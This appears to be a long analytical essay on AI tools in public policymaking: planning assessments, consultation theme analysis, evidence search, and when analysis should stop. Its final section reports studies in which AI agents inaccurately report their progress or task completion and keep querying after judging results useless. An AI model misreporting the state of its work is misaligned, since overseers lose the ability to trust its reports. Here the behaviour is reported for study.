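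Splitting works well for Extract, although one kind of error raises a question of purpose. Extract sometimes listed trees that were missing from the existing records because someone had felled them since the order. Its output matched the order but not the street. Which one the record should match depends on what people will use it for, but a council can decide that once and apply the decision to every order.

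### Drafting the decision

PlanAssist, formerly Augmented Planning Decisions, goes further by helping officers assess householder applications, in which people ask to extend or alter their homes. These make up nearly 70 per cent of all planning applications, according to the government's press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026). But the tender in the science and technology department's *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2025) gives a share of 69 per cent for a wider group that also includes advertisements and changes of use.

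Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British AI company Faculty won the contract, worth £8.2 million, in February 2026. Trials began in May in Barnet, Camden and Dorset, as i.AI records in *Building better planning*. The developers' accounts, by Maltby and Leow (2026), in *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system*, and Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, describe these steps:

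1. The tool extracts the details of the application, points out gaps and checks the site against local maps.
2. It finds the national and local policies that apply and gives a provisional view on whether the proposal complies, with citations.
3. It summarises the comments from neighbours and official consultees.
4. It recommends that the officer accept the application, accept it with conditions or decline it, and drafts a report with reasons.

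The officer can open each step to see which information the tool used, edit the draft, and overrule the recommendation.

Some of this work has right answers that don't depend on anyone's view of housing. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a different British tool that checks whether a site plan has a north arrow and an acceptable scale, such as 1:1250. A model finds the markings, a simple program applies the rule, and an officer confirms the result.

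The recommendation is different, because the officer may have to weigh the father's bedroom against the neighbour's light. In MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), the ministry promises that balancing competing considerations "remains with the officer, and that will not change". But the tender was for a tool that would help with "planning balance evaluation" and "decision reasoning", and Maltby and Leow describe one that proposes an outcome. An officer can keep full legal control of a decision and still begin every case with a proposed answer on the screen. Under a strict split, the tool would stop after the checks and summaries.

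Supporters can reply that most loft conversions leave little to weigh, because the council settled the main questions of value when it adopted its policies, and an application that meets all of them should get permission. That is a good defence for routine cases, but the bedroom for the disabled father also arrives as a householder application, and somebody has to recognise that it isn't routine. If the draft only reports that the extension fails the 45-degree rule, an officer in a hurry may not look for a reason to make an exception.

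### Fifty-eight per cent

In the trials' best-known result, Larter and Thacker (2026) report in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* that PlanAssist cuts the time for householder assessments by "up to 58%". *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), a guide from the architecture firm Urbanist Architecture, explains that the figure refers to officers' average working time on assessment tasks, not the wait between application and decision. The difference between "up to" and "average" matters because a typical council can expect a saving of about 58% only if that is the average. If it is the most that any council or task achieved, the typical saving is smaller.

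Suppose an officer spends five hours on an application that takes eight weeks. Cutting the officer's time by 58 per cent saves 2.9 hours. The 21 days of public consultation still have to pass, and the officer may still need to visit the site or wait for a revised drawing. But the applicant could save much more than three hours. If the file spends three weeks in a pile because officers have too much to do, faster work on every file will shorten that wait.

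The government wants to halve the wait from eight weeks to four. Its tender excluded consultation, site visits and committee timetables from that target because software could not be expected to shorten them. The June press release promised four weeks "in an average case" without mentioning the exclusions. A council that reports a 58 per cent saving may therefore disappoint residents who are still waiting in week seven.

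The saving also needs to account for the time officers spend checking and correcting drafts. And the three councils volunteered, so they may have been keener or better prepared than most. The next stage should help with this. According to Urbanist Architecture, twelve more councils are joining in three groups to test PlanAssist on live applications for a year: Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster. The government intends to offer it to every English council by the end of 2027, and councils will be free to refuse.

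### When officers agree with the draft

A fast draft is valuable only if it is accurate or officers notice its errors. How often they accept drafts is an ambiguous measure, because a high rate could mean either that the tool is good or that nobody is checking.

The tool that Malmqvist and Barber describe shows the difficulty. It labels documents and finds personal information that the council must remove before publication. Four British authorities are piloting it, but the published results come from an earlier controlled test with 440 documents. Users accepted 92 per cent of its suggestions, and the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35. The tool also found 94 per cent of the addresses it should have found. The acceptance rate does not reflect the 6 per cent it missed, because that rate covers only what the tool suggested. PlanAssist could have the same weakness if it misses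 a policy or overlooks a tree order. Urbanist Architecture warns that such omissions may leave a report "looking reassuringly complete".

Agreement with past decisions is a poor measure too. If a council approves nine householder applications in ten, a tool that always recommended approval would match 90 per cent of its decisions. It would be useless for the remaining tenth, where careful thought matters most to the neighbours.

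In a better test, officers would record a provisional decision in a random sample of cases before seeing the draft. Researchers could then count how often officers change their minds, and ask independent planners whether the changes were improvements. The experiments on slanted chatbots give some reason to expect that drafts will influence people. But planning officers have training and a legal duty to justify their decisions, so the effect on them could be much smaller.

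Officers' reliance on drafts also matters more than it did a year ago. A national scheme that took effect on 31 October 2026 changes which applications officers must decide and which may go to a committee of elected councillors. The government introduced it partly to speed up decisions on larger extensions and loft conversions. The two reforms are separate, but where they overlap, councillors will no longer have the chance to question a draft that an officer accepts too readily.

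### Speed and the housing dispute

The strongest argument that PlanAssist does not affect the dispute over housing is that approving a loft conversion does not determine where a town should grow. People can disagree about building on farmland and still agree that nobody should wait months for a decision about a window. If the tool frees officers to work on large housing schemes, those schemes may even get the careful discussion they need.

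But ministers also present the tool as part of a plan to build 1.5 million homes. Extensions only enlarge existing homes, so the tool could add new ones only indirectly, by giving officers time to decide large applications sooner. That assumes slow decisions are a main cause of the shortage. Others blame land prices, too little public money for social housing, or builders who limit their output. Oliver Letwin's 2018 review for the government found that builders on very large sites complete homes only as fast as they can sell them without lowering local prices. If he was right, quicker permissions would add few homes on those sites.

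Speed is therefore a reasonable measure of how well a council processes householder applications, but a poor measure of whether it is dealing with the housing shortage. Because speed is so easy to measure, people may come to use it to judge both. An officer who negotiates for three weeks to move a window and satisfy both households then looks less efficient than one who refuses the application at once, or approves it and leaves the neighbour overlooked.

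Rittel and Webber's warning also applies more to PlanAssist than to Extract. Once councils can process householder applications cheaply, they have less reason to ask why some of them need permission at all. PlanAssist also assesses proposals against existing policies, so a council that rewrote its policies would have to check the tool again. But a year of near-perfect agreement on simple loft conversions would be good evidence for dropping the requirement. Extract could make reform easier, because a government that can see every conservation area on one map can estimate a new rule's effects before adopting it.

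Since the twelve councils are joining in stages, researchers can compare those that have the tool with those still waiting for it. They should record the share of similar applications each council approves, how often officers negotiate changes, what conditions they attach, and how they spend the hours saved. If decisions stay much the same and officers move to large housing schemes, the government will have separated a tame part from a wicked problem. If approval rates shift or officers rarely negotiate any more, the pursuit of speed will have changed the decisions. If councils respond by cutting planning posts, the time saved will not lead to the promised new homes, even if every loft conversion is decided correctly.

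Appeals give incomplete evidence of mistakes because in England only applicants can appeal, not neighbours. A tool biased towards approval would therefore do well if judged by appeals. To find wrongful approvals, independent planners would have to reassess a sample of approved cases without seeing the drafts, and someone would have to ask the neighbours about those cases.

Five of the fifteen councils are London boroughs. The London Assembly, which scrutinises the city's mayor, is holding an inquiry into the use of AI in planning (*How is AI being used in planning in London?*, 2026). In late November, the Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026) confirmed that the inquiry would continue. The Assembly could ask the five boroughs for approval rates and records of overruled drafts now, while other councils still work without the tool and can be used for comparison.

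## Who sets the framing when AI prepares the evidence?

PlanAssist summarises neighbours' comments before a planning officer weighs them, and similar tools now prepare evidence for ministers. All four positions on AI advice assume that people choose the framing, but people often deliberate from a summary. If software has sorted ten thousand letters into twelve themes, the people deliberating may never see a framing that did not become a theme.

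A civil servant who skims a sample of letters and draws up headings also leaves things out. The important questions are at what stage a tool fixes the framing and whether anyone could notice.

### Four readings of the same documents

In *Governing the evidence base* (2026), Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge compared four ways of analysing 63 United Nations documents about AI from 2017 to 2024. The task was thematic analysis, in which an analyst attaches short labels, or codes, to passages of text and then groups the codes into themes. Five experts did this by hand and set the standard for depth. The table gives the results of the other three methods, as Leam (2026) reports in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*.

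| Method | How it worked | Codes | Themes or topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | A custom version of GPT-4 followed a written protocol, and the researchers built themes from its codes | 713 | 12 |
| Scripted | A program sent each document to a GPT model with fixed instructions | 473 | 57, later cut to 9 |
| Topic model | Statistical software looked for words that occur together | None | 14 |

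The scripted program analysed each document separately, so the same idea could appear under several names. Turobov and Coyle reduced its 57 overlapping themes to nine in two further passes, one to merge themes and one to resolve the remaining overlaps. They wrote the criteria for this themselves and checked the surviving themes against the codes and quotations. In their view, whoever writes such criteria "decides which themes exist".

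A small invented example shows why. Suppose a council asks residents about the buses and gets four comments:

| Comment | Grouped by what the bus company could change | Grouped by what people have to go without |
|---|---|---|
| The last bus leaves before my shift ends. | Timetable | Work |
| I can't afford the fare to the hospital. | Fares | Health care |
| There is no bus on Sundays, so I never see my sister. | Timetable | Family |
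| The clinic moved and the bus route didn't. | Routes | Health care |

The main theme is the timetable under the first criterion and health care under the second. Neither grouping misreports anybody, but the first will probably lead the council to consider later buses, while the second might lead somebody to ask why the clinic moved. The criterion for merging comments therefore strongly influences the choice of explanation, and through it the choice of remedy.

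The number of topics is also a choice. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) set its software to produce exactly ten topics for each policy area, partly to match the maximum number of variables in its scoring scheme. Any concern that would have formed an eleventh topic had to go into one of the ten.

Turobov and Coyle's experts caught relationships and assumptions that were implicit in the texts, while the models missed important context. This is a serious weakness on a wicked problem, because a framing is often an unstated assumption. A report on AI in poor countries might be written on the assumption that those countries should adopt AI faster, yet never state this in a sentence that a model could quote.

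The models were from 2024, and current ones would probably miss less. All four methods also found the same broad areas: human rights, ethics, security, international cooperation and sustainable development. A minister who only wants to know which subjects come up could therefore use any of the four. But Turobov and Coyle point out that even with a better model, the question of who writes the criteria for merging themes would remain.

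### Replies with no reason

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Consult, a tool from the Incubator for AI (i.AI), the team that built Extract, sorts these into themes. In May 2025 the science department, DSIT, published a description of the steps:

1. A language model expands the consultation question with context, typically from a summary of the consultation's aims.
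2. It classifies each reply as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It extracts topics from batches of replies.
4. It merges similar topics into a much shorter list.
5. It rewords the topics in neutral language.
6. It assigns each reply to the topics it fits.

By the time officials review the list, before the last step, the department has chosen the question and the model has processed the replies with the department's aims in view. A reply from someone who thinks the department has asked the wrong question fits poorly into step two. Step four involves the same kind of decision as merging the 57 themes.

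In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four officials approved the themes, and six checked which themes Consult had assigned to replies. Those six left its choices unchanged for 60 per cent of replies, and their corrections barely changed the ranking of themes.

But the officials added the label "Other" to 14 per cent of replies. Sometimes they had found a theme missing from the list, and sometimes they were marking a negative comment or had overlooked an existing theme. They used the label 793 times in all, compared with 47 times for Consult. In about a third of the cases where they added it, they also removed the label "No Reason Given". Consult had recorded these people as giving no reason, but an official saw one that the list did not cover.

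The officials later concluded that Consult's longer list, from before the final merging, had covered most of these replies, so the merging had dropped themes the tool had already found. Anyone who compared the two lists could have noticed this, but the officials could not change the themes once they had approved them. The stable ranking is not very reassuring either, because it leaves out any theme that isn't on the list.

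The officials shaped the list too. They split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into a separate theme for each characteristic, such as age or disability. This was sensible, since they knew what the government had to decide, but the department's view of the decision therefore affected how it interpreted the replies.

A larger evaluation had better results. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefit reform in which 125 reviewers checked 87,738 replies. In the main round, they chose "None of the above" for 4.5 per cent of replies, or about 3,200. The rate was almost the same for people who reported a disability (4.41 per cent) as for those who did not (4.39 per cent). This is good evidence that the list of themes covered disabled people's replies no worse than other people's.

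The headline result is weaker. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 per cent of replies, while two reviewers gave identical themes for only 65 per cent. i.AI concluded that Consult agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. But the reviewers were correcting Consult's themes rather than assigning their own from scratch, so this gap could appear even if Consult's themes were mediocre. If two reviewers each changed the themes for a random 20 replies out of 100, Consult would agree with each of them on 80, but they would both have left only about 64 unchanged.

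The two percentages also come from different rounds, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes in between. Replies to a campaign website show how much a score can change between rounds. i.AI measured agreement with the F1 score:

*F1* = 2 × themes that both assigned ÷ (themes Consult assigned + themes the reviewer assigned)

If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. On the campaign replies, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers in the first round, slightly below the 0.48 the reviewers scored against each other. In the second round, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer.

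In an earlier test that DSIT describes, two policy advisers labelled 600 replies each, and a senior adviser decided which labels were correct. The two advisers chose the correct label 70 to 73 per cent of the time, and the AI did so 62 per cent of the time. The test was small and used GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how well Consult works now. Comparing the tool with people who label replies on their own is still the fairer method.

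DSIT has promised that officials "will always review the themes" and how the tool sorts replies into them. The Scottish officials understandably wanted to stop checking every reply, since the tool is meant to save time. According to *Consult* (2026), teams are joining a waiting list ahead of a full rollout across government in 2027. Local councils may follow. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot for local plans. It treats grouping and summarising replies as work that comes "before the deeper analysis can begin", although on a contested plan, grouping the replies is already much of the analysis.

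### Searching for what works

Policy Atlas, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, is used earlier in the process. It searches research papers and government reports for policies that others have tried. An official types a question, and a language model suggests narrower ones. The tool then screens the documents it finds and sorts their contents into issues, interventions and outcomes. It also rates the evidence for each intervention on a scale that, according to Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints*, runs from one for anecdotes to five for a large, robust randomised trial.

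*What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports on pilots that included 40 people in the health department and 10 in the Cabinet Office. Participants tried the tool on live policy questions over several weeks. One research officer in the health department had to find out quickly which solutions other countries used and how good the evidence was. The officer said the tool saved a great deal of time in finding evidence but none in understanding and weighing it.

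Some officials also hoped Policy Atlas would widen their options. A former deputy director at the Cabinet Office called British policy "parochial" and wanted many more initial ideas. Language models tend to repeat the same few solutions when people ask for the best one, so a tool that searches documents from around the world could be an improvement. But the published results are mainly users' comments, and nobody has yet reported whether teams that used the tool considered different options from teams that did not.

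The official's choice of question starts to set the framing. An official who asks how to help people lose weight will get different documents from one who asks why cheap food is fattening. Nesta found that users of all technical abilities needed help formulating a question, so the model's suggestions may have a large influence on which one they choose.

The rating scale adds to this, because researchers can randomly assign people to a weight-loss app much more easily than they can assign countries to an advertising ban. The app can therefore earn a five more easily, even if the ban would do more good. Rating the app higher is fair, because the evidence for it is stronger. But an official who reads only the top of the list could conclude that obesity is mainly a matter of personal habits. A generalist with a day to write a briefing might not notice this skew, which a specialist in food policy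 probably would.

### Canada's 26 questions

In October 2025 the Canadian government consulted the public about its next AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organisations gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. The responsible department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), had four language models sort the answers into themes. It also used some of the resulting text in its report, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* (2026). Staff checked that the system put at least 90 per cent of responses in the right category, but this does not show whether the categories themselves were appropriate.

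Much of the framing was in the survey questions. One asked how Canada could get "more and stronger AI industrial champions" and which supports would make them "own the podium". People who thought Canada should slow down could write that, but the department would file their answer under scaling champions and attracting investment. A group of civil society organisations and individuals boycotted the consultation, partly because they thought the survey favoured certain outcomes, and set up their own.

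The department's summary affected the framing again. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa found calls for meaningful and strict regulation throughout the report, but its conclusion referred to regulatory clarity and a "general consensus" on standards, audits and AI literacy. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa calls this consensus "rather convenient" for a government that was probably heading that way already. The department did keep a call for strict liability laws in the conclusion. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost objects that the department did not disclose its prompts or its criteria for classifying answers, and that its summary reduced real conflicts to "a false consensus".

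Outsiders could make these criticisms because the department had published the answers and the reports of its expert task force. Journalists did their own count for BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* and found words about economic growth in 35 per cent of entries, ethical harms in 32 per cent, environmental harms in 27 per cent and productivity in 21 per cent. The official report gave no such figures, so its readers could not tell that ethical harms came up in nearly as many entries as economic growth.

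The count has its own limits. Some questions used words such as "ethically" and "investment", and people may simply have repeated those words. BetaKit also took its four themes from the government's summary, so it could correct the weight the government gave each theme but was unlikely to find one the government had missed.

### A room in Downing Street

Laura Gilbert, who directed i.AI in 2024, thinks critics should look harder at how governments make policy without such tools. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls watching, more than once, "four blokes from the same school" write a policy overnight in Downing Street, with a pizza and a few beers, for announcement the next morning. In her experience, when policies fail, it is almost always because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed the flaws. Even a tool that loses some themes brings many more people's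 views into policymaking than four people drafting overnight.

Her main example only partly supports her argument. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice gave much of the probation service to 21 private companies and paid them by results. Reoffending figures took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. Ending the contracts early cost £467 million. But the ministry had gone ahead despite warnings from probation staff, so a faster summary would not have changed its decision.

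A second case fits her argument better. In 2022 the ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", saying that soft language had damaged public confidence. Gilbert found no polling to support this, and decades of research on how labels affect people who leave prison apparently went unread. A tool like Policy Atlas could find that research in minutes, but an official who asked it about public confidence might never see the studies on reoffending.

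The other worry is who gets heard. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) warns that better analysis of an unrepresentative group "is still an analysis of an unrepresentative group". It reports a complaint that a small number of directly affected residents dominate many planning consultations. Canada gave the public one month to respond, which Scassa thinks favoured people with time and resources. Of the roughly 3,100 people who gave their age, 5 per cent were 65 or older.

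Gilbert's argument and this worry are compatible. Eleven thousand volunteers are a much better source of objections than four men, because one person with the right objection is enough. But the volunteers' replies are a poor guide to how many Canadians share a view, and a tool that produces a ranked list of themes encourages officials to use them that way.

### What the safeguards catch

Turobov and Coyle want every department to keep a written protocol for each analysis and to treat it as a governance document. Theirs specified the model's role, the steps to follow and the output format, and required a quotation for every code. A protocol lets an outsider see what the analysts asked for, which Attard-Frost could not do in Canada. But GPT-4 followed its instructions inconsistently, so a department also needs to keep the output. An outsider also has to know enough about the subject to notice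 when a reasonable-looking instruction has excluded something.

Quotations let a reader catch distortions. *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2024) includes some of the codes from the assisted method with the passages they came from. In one passage, the UN Secretary-General says that weapons able to kill without human involvement "should be prohibited by international law". The model coded this as "Regulation of Autonomous Weapons". A diplomat who read both would see at once that the code had turned a ban into regulation, but someone who read only the list of codes would not. The topic model provided no quotations, so readers cannot check its 14 topics in this way.

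Officials can use quotations to spot a theme that misrepresents a passage, but not to find passages that no theme covers. They can look for those by reading a random sample of replies, including some that the tool has marked as giving no reason. They also need plenty of examples for each theme on the list. The Scottish officials first saw three replies for each theme, found that too few, and got ten.

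People who took part in a consultation are well placed to notice when a summary leaves out their views. Dembrane, a Dutch product, records small-group conversations, identifies themes and shows the analysis while participants are still in the room, so they can challenge it. Consultation Guru reports the company's claim of almost 3,000 projects in two years, which shows demand but doesn't show whether the corrections improve the result. A government could try something similar in writing by sending people the themes it assigned to their replies and asking whether it had missed the point, although this would still leave out people who never replied.

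The most direct way to check framing is to analyze the same evidence under different criteria. The law professor Michael Geist put the Canadian task force's 32 reports into ChatGPT and Perplexity. Scassa reports that he concluded the official summary had overstated the agreement. His experiment can't establish which summary was right, but it does show that the consensus depended partly on the method, which a minister ought to know.

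The parallel analysts need to differ in outlook as well as in software. In *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), two researchers named the themes independently before agreeing on a final list. Both were experts in European AI policy and may have shared blind spots. For the bus consultation, a transport planner and a nurse would make a better pair.

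### One set of replies, two summaries

An experiment could show whether a tool changes the framing of a decision. Researchers would use the same tool to produce two accurate summaries of the replies to a real consultation, one grouping replies by the change requested and the other by the harm described. They would then randomly assign teams of officials to read one of the summaries or a large random sample of the replies. Each team would write down what the problem is, what causes it and what would count as improvement, then choose a policy. Judges who did not know which material a team had read would compare the answers.

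Officials given the same summary will still disagree somewhat, so each version needs many teams. If descriptions of the problem varied no more between teams with different summaries than between teams with the same one, the criteria would matter less than Turobov and Coyle believe. If the descriptions differed but the chosen policies did not, the tool would have changed how officials explain a decision without changing the decision. If the policies differed too, whoever wrote the criteria would have influenced the outcome without taking part in the discussion.

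The researchers could test the safeguards in the same way, by giving some teams the protocol, some the quotations and some both summaries. They could also add a few replies arguing that the consultation asks the wrong question, and count how many teams mention that argument. The teams that read the replies themselves would show how often officials overlook the argument when they don't use software.

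## When should the analysis stop?

A wicked problem has no stopping rule, so an official working on one cannot tell from the problem itself when she has read enough. If she suspects that a summary of public comments has left something out, she can ask for another, then a third. Rittel and Webber attributed the lack of a stopping rule partly to endless chains of cause and effect. Someone who has worked out how a new road affects traffic can go on to shops, then wages, then schools, and each step might improve the plan.

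Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, and say "That's good enough" or "I like this solution". AI weakens these limits by making analysis fast and cheap, so somebody has to deliberately choose when to stop.

### An eight-hour job

In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Holden Karnofsky describes what this kind of research feels like. After co-founding GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, in 2007, he tried to write a page explaining what its recommendations meant. In his first draft, he claimed that GiveWell looked for the charity that saves the most lives per dollar, but he realised it hadn't found that charity. In his second, he admitted that GiveWell had picked a favourite from the charities that answered its emails, and he couldn't see why anyone would want to read that.

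He then settled on a claim in between, that the top charities were the ones with verifiable evidence of their impact. To defend it, he decided to check the websites of 48 charities that had not taken part. He got through six in the first hour and expected the whole list to take eight hours. Then he started reading research on wells that one charity had cited. Two weeks later he was a third of the way down the list and thinking "This will never end". He sprinted for another week and got to 60 per cent.

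Karnofsky reconstructed this from memory and warns that the details may be wrong. He attributes the difficulty to posing his question and answering it at the same time, a cause that would apply to most wicked problems. Each version of the claim needed different evidence, and he later thought he could have avoided much of the work by rewording a sentence. The page eventually went up, but he now considers that first version of GiveWell "pretty bad", and none of its top charities were still on the list a few years later. He still thinks it was worth publishing as one step in a longer discussion.

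### Fifty reports by Friday

A current AI agent could probably check all 48 websites and read the research on wells in an afternoon. That would have saved Karnofsky weeks, but he would still have had to decide which claim to defend, and he might have gone on to test every claim he could think of.

Councils face the same temptation. When a consultant's report costs £40,000 and takes three months, a council will buy one and argue about it. The council could have fifty within a week if an AI system can write something comparable in an hour for a few pounds. Elections and legal deadlines still force a decision eventually, and councillors have limited time to read. But the council can no longer cite cost as a reason to refuse more analysis, which helps anyone who gains from delay.

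Cheap analysis also makes it easier to stop when the result is convenient. Suppose that one analysis in ten, depending on its assumptions, favours a bypass. A councillor who wants the bypass and can afford only one report will probably be disappointed. If he can run twenty independent analyses, he has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one he likes, and he can stop there and publish it. A council can prevent this by fixing the number of analyses in advance and publishing them all.

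### Is another study worth the wait?

Economists decide when to stop by comparing the cost of a study, including the cost of delay, with its value of information, which is the amount by which it would improve the expected result of a decision. If the cost is higher, the council should decide without the study.

Suppose that a coastal town has to choose between raising its sea wall and building a barrier across the harbour mouth. The right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. On present knowledge, the council would choose correctly 60 per cent of the time, so its decision is worth 60 on average. A further study would raise that to 75 per cent. If each month of delay costs 10, then

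*net value* = (0.75 − 0.60) × 100 − 10 × *months*

A one-month study gains 15 and costs 10, so it pays. A two-month study costs 20 and does not.

A study has value only if it could change the decision. Suppose the council is 60 per cent confident in the wall. If studies of this kind find the right option three times in four, a result in favour of the barrier would make the barrier the better bet, at 67 per cent. If they are right only 55 per cent of the time, the wall would still be the better bet after the same result. The council would then build the wall whatever the study found, so the study would be worthless even if it were free. This is the best argument against the fiftieth report. Reports from the same AI model are especially likely to be too weak to change the decision, because they may all repeat one mistake.

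The calculation relies on a fixed list of outcomes and an agreed value for each. Suppose that halfway through the study, a resident argues that the town should help people move to higher ground. In her view, the wall and the barrier would each help for only a short time, so choosing correctly between them is worth 20 rather than 100. By her values, the study adds only 3, which is less than a month's delay loses, so she wants to stop it. The harbour master still values the right choice at 100 and wants the study to continue. They agree on every probability but disagree about whether to stop, because they frame the problem differently and so value the outcomes differently.

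The council also could not have worked out beforehand what hearing from her would be worth, because moving the town was not among its options. An analyst could add an allowance for surprises, but would have to guess its size.

### Good enough

Herbert Simon proposed a simpler rule in the 1950s. He thought people rarely compare all their options and instead set a standard and take the first option they find that meets it, which he called satisficing. The town could look for a scheme that protects 500 homes from a once-in-a-century flood, costs less than £30 million and keeps the harbour open, and stop at the first one that qualifies.

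Satisficing needs no probabilities, and the council can publish its standards before the search begins, so they are harder to change later. But satisficing works best when searching is hard. Simon expected people to lower their standards after a long, fruitless search and to raise them when good options were easy to find. If an AI system produces three hundred acceptable schemes in an hour, the council has good reason to raise its standards and search again. If the council takes the first acceptable scheme instead, the order of the search determines which scheme it chooses.

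The standards also contain a framing of the problem. If the standard is to protect 500 homes, a plan to move people to higher ground fails before anyone considers it. AI systems that research a question and write a long report have the same difficulty. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes one that sets out, before each step, what evidence will be enough, so that its agents don't finish too soon. That is sensible when a company knows what it wants to find out, but on a wicked problem, conditions written at the start reflect what people believed before they had learned anything from the work.

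### Small steps

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) imagined an official in charge of inflation policy. In theory, the official would rank every relevant value, from full employment to protecting small savings, then list every possible policy, including abolishing all prices, and work out which policy served those values best. Lindblom thought this would take a "prodigious inquiry" into what people want and equally prodigious calculations. A real official would aim to keep prices level, allow for one or two other goals and ignore the rest.

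On this account, which its supporters call incrementalism, the official compares a few policies close to the present one, tries one, and expects to return to the question later. The analysis can stop early because no decision is meant to be the last. Jonathan Bendor's *Incrementalism* (2015) concludes that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive analysis has stood up well, largely because it rests on sound evidence about people's cognitive limits. AI weakens that part of the argument because it can compare thousands of inflation policies, but people would still disagree about how many jobs price stability is worth.

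Officials who work in small steps also know how each step led to the next. Travelwest's *Incrementalism or muddling through* (2020), a summary for transport planners, explains that outsiders lack this knowledge, so an official and an outsider may both talk intelligently and still find each other unsatisfactory. An AI advisor lacks it too, unless somebody gives it the history.

Small steps can also block a larger change, as Rittel and Webber warned about computerised administration. Suppose the coastal town raises its wall by twenty centimetres every ten years because each time that is the cheapest way to keep people dry. Each higher wall encourages builders to put more houses behind it. The town might have been able to afford to move a hundred households at the start, but not the four hundred who live there later. A series of sensible decisions could therefore leave the town with no alternative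 to the wall.

### A lake with sell-by dates

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method meant to keep the flexibility of small steps without drifting into a dead end like this. It produces a map of possible sequences of actions rather than a final answer. Planners first set numerical targets. They then estimate a "sell-by date" for each action, roughly when it will stop meeting the targets, and draw the routes from each action to those that could replace it, in a diagram that looks like a metro map. Finally, they choose signposts to monitor and triggers, the values at which they will change course or reassess the plan.

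Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry summers. They defined success as no floods, no harm to nature, and a water shortage no more than once in ten years, for the next century. These are some of their estimates for the water supply:

| Action | Sufficient until |
|---|---|
| Improve the current policy with flexible lake levels | 2030–2040 |
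| Raise the spring level slightly (to +0.1 m) | 2050–2060 |
| Use water more efficiently in the region | 2050–2070 |
| Raise the spring level further (to +0.6 m) | 2070–2090 |
| Grow crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 |

They drew preferred routes for people with three different worldviews. The first group wants the government to control the water, the second wants farming to adapt to the environment, and the third trusts markets and technology. The routes overlap at the start before diverging, and all three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step. The government could therefore act without deciding who was right. To keep the other routes open, it could fund research on new crops and restrict building that would prevent a higher lake level.

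*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* groups this method with robust decision making and treats the modelling as a way for people to discover together what is possible. The method also helps people decide when to stop, because the map shows how long a decision can wait. If an AI system can redo the analysis overnight, opponents of a plan can demand a new review every day. Agreed triggers for reopening the question let the council refuse until one of them occurs.

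The Dutch example was an illustration, based largely on expert judgment and simplified assumptions, and its dates depend heavily on the target. Haasnoot and colleagues first estimated that the current policy would last about 30 years with a target that allowed a water shortage once in ten years. Newer model results showed that the policy might last about 50 years with that target, and that 30 years matched a much stricter one, a shortage once in a hundred years. It is also far easier to set a target for "enough fresh water" than for "a good place to live". Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers sometimes keep targets vague and that the map works best with a single main objective.

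Triggers must also come early enough to leave time for building, and natural variation can hide a trend in floods or droughts for years. Haasnoot and colleagues include society's changing values and expectations among their signposts, which is the most promising part for wicked problems. The coastal town could promise to reopen its plan if the sea rises by a certain amount, or if a thousand residents sign a statement that the plan addresses the wrong problem. The second condition would work even for a framing nobody had thought of when the council made the promise.

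### How AI agents decide that they have finished

The town might hope to let the AI system decide when to stop. Agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine, already make this decision. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) examined 17 widely used software frameworks for running agents. In 13 of them, the model's output determines whether work continues. Often the run ends when the model writes a reply without using a tool.

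Wang and colleagues also tested how accurately models report their progress, using customer service tasks that software can check. Midway through a telecoms task, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 reported the right stage less than 12 per cent of the time. The newer GPT-6 Astra was right every time at that point, ignoring formatting errors, but it correctly reported that a task was complete only 48 per cent of the time, even though these tasks, unlike wicked problems, have a definite end.

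Agents also carry on after they have stopped learning anything. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant text. The agents called the results useless at least 97 per cent of the time, but most kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, and it then chose to answer only one of those questions. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

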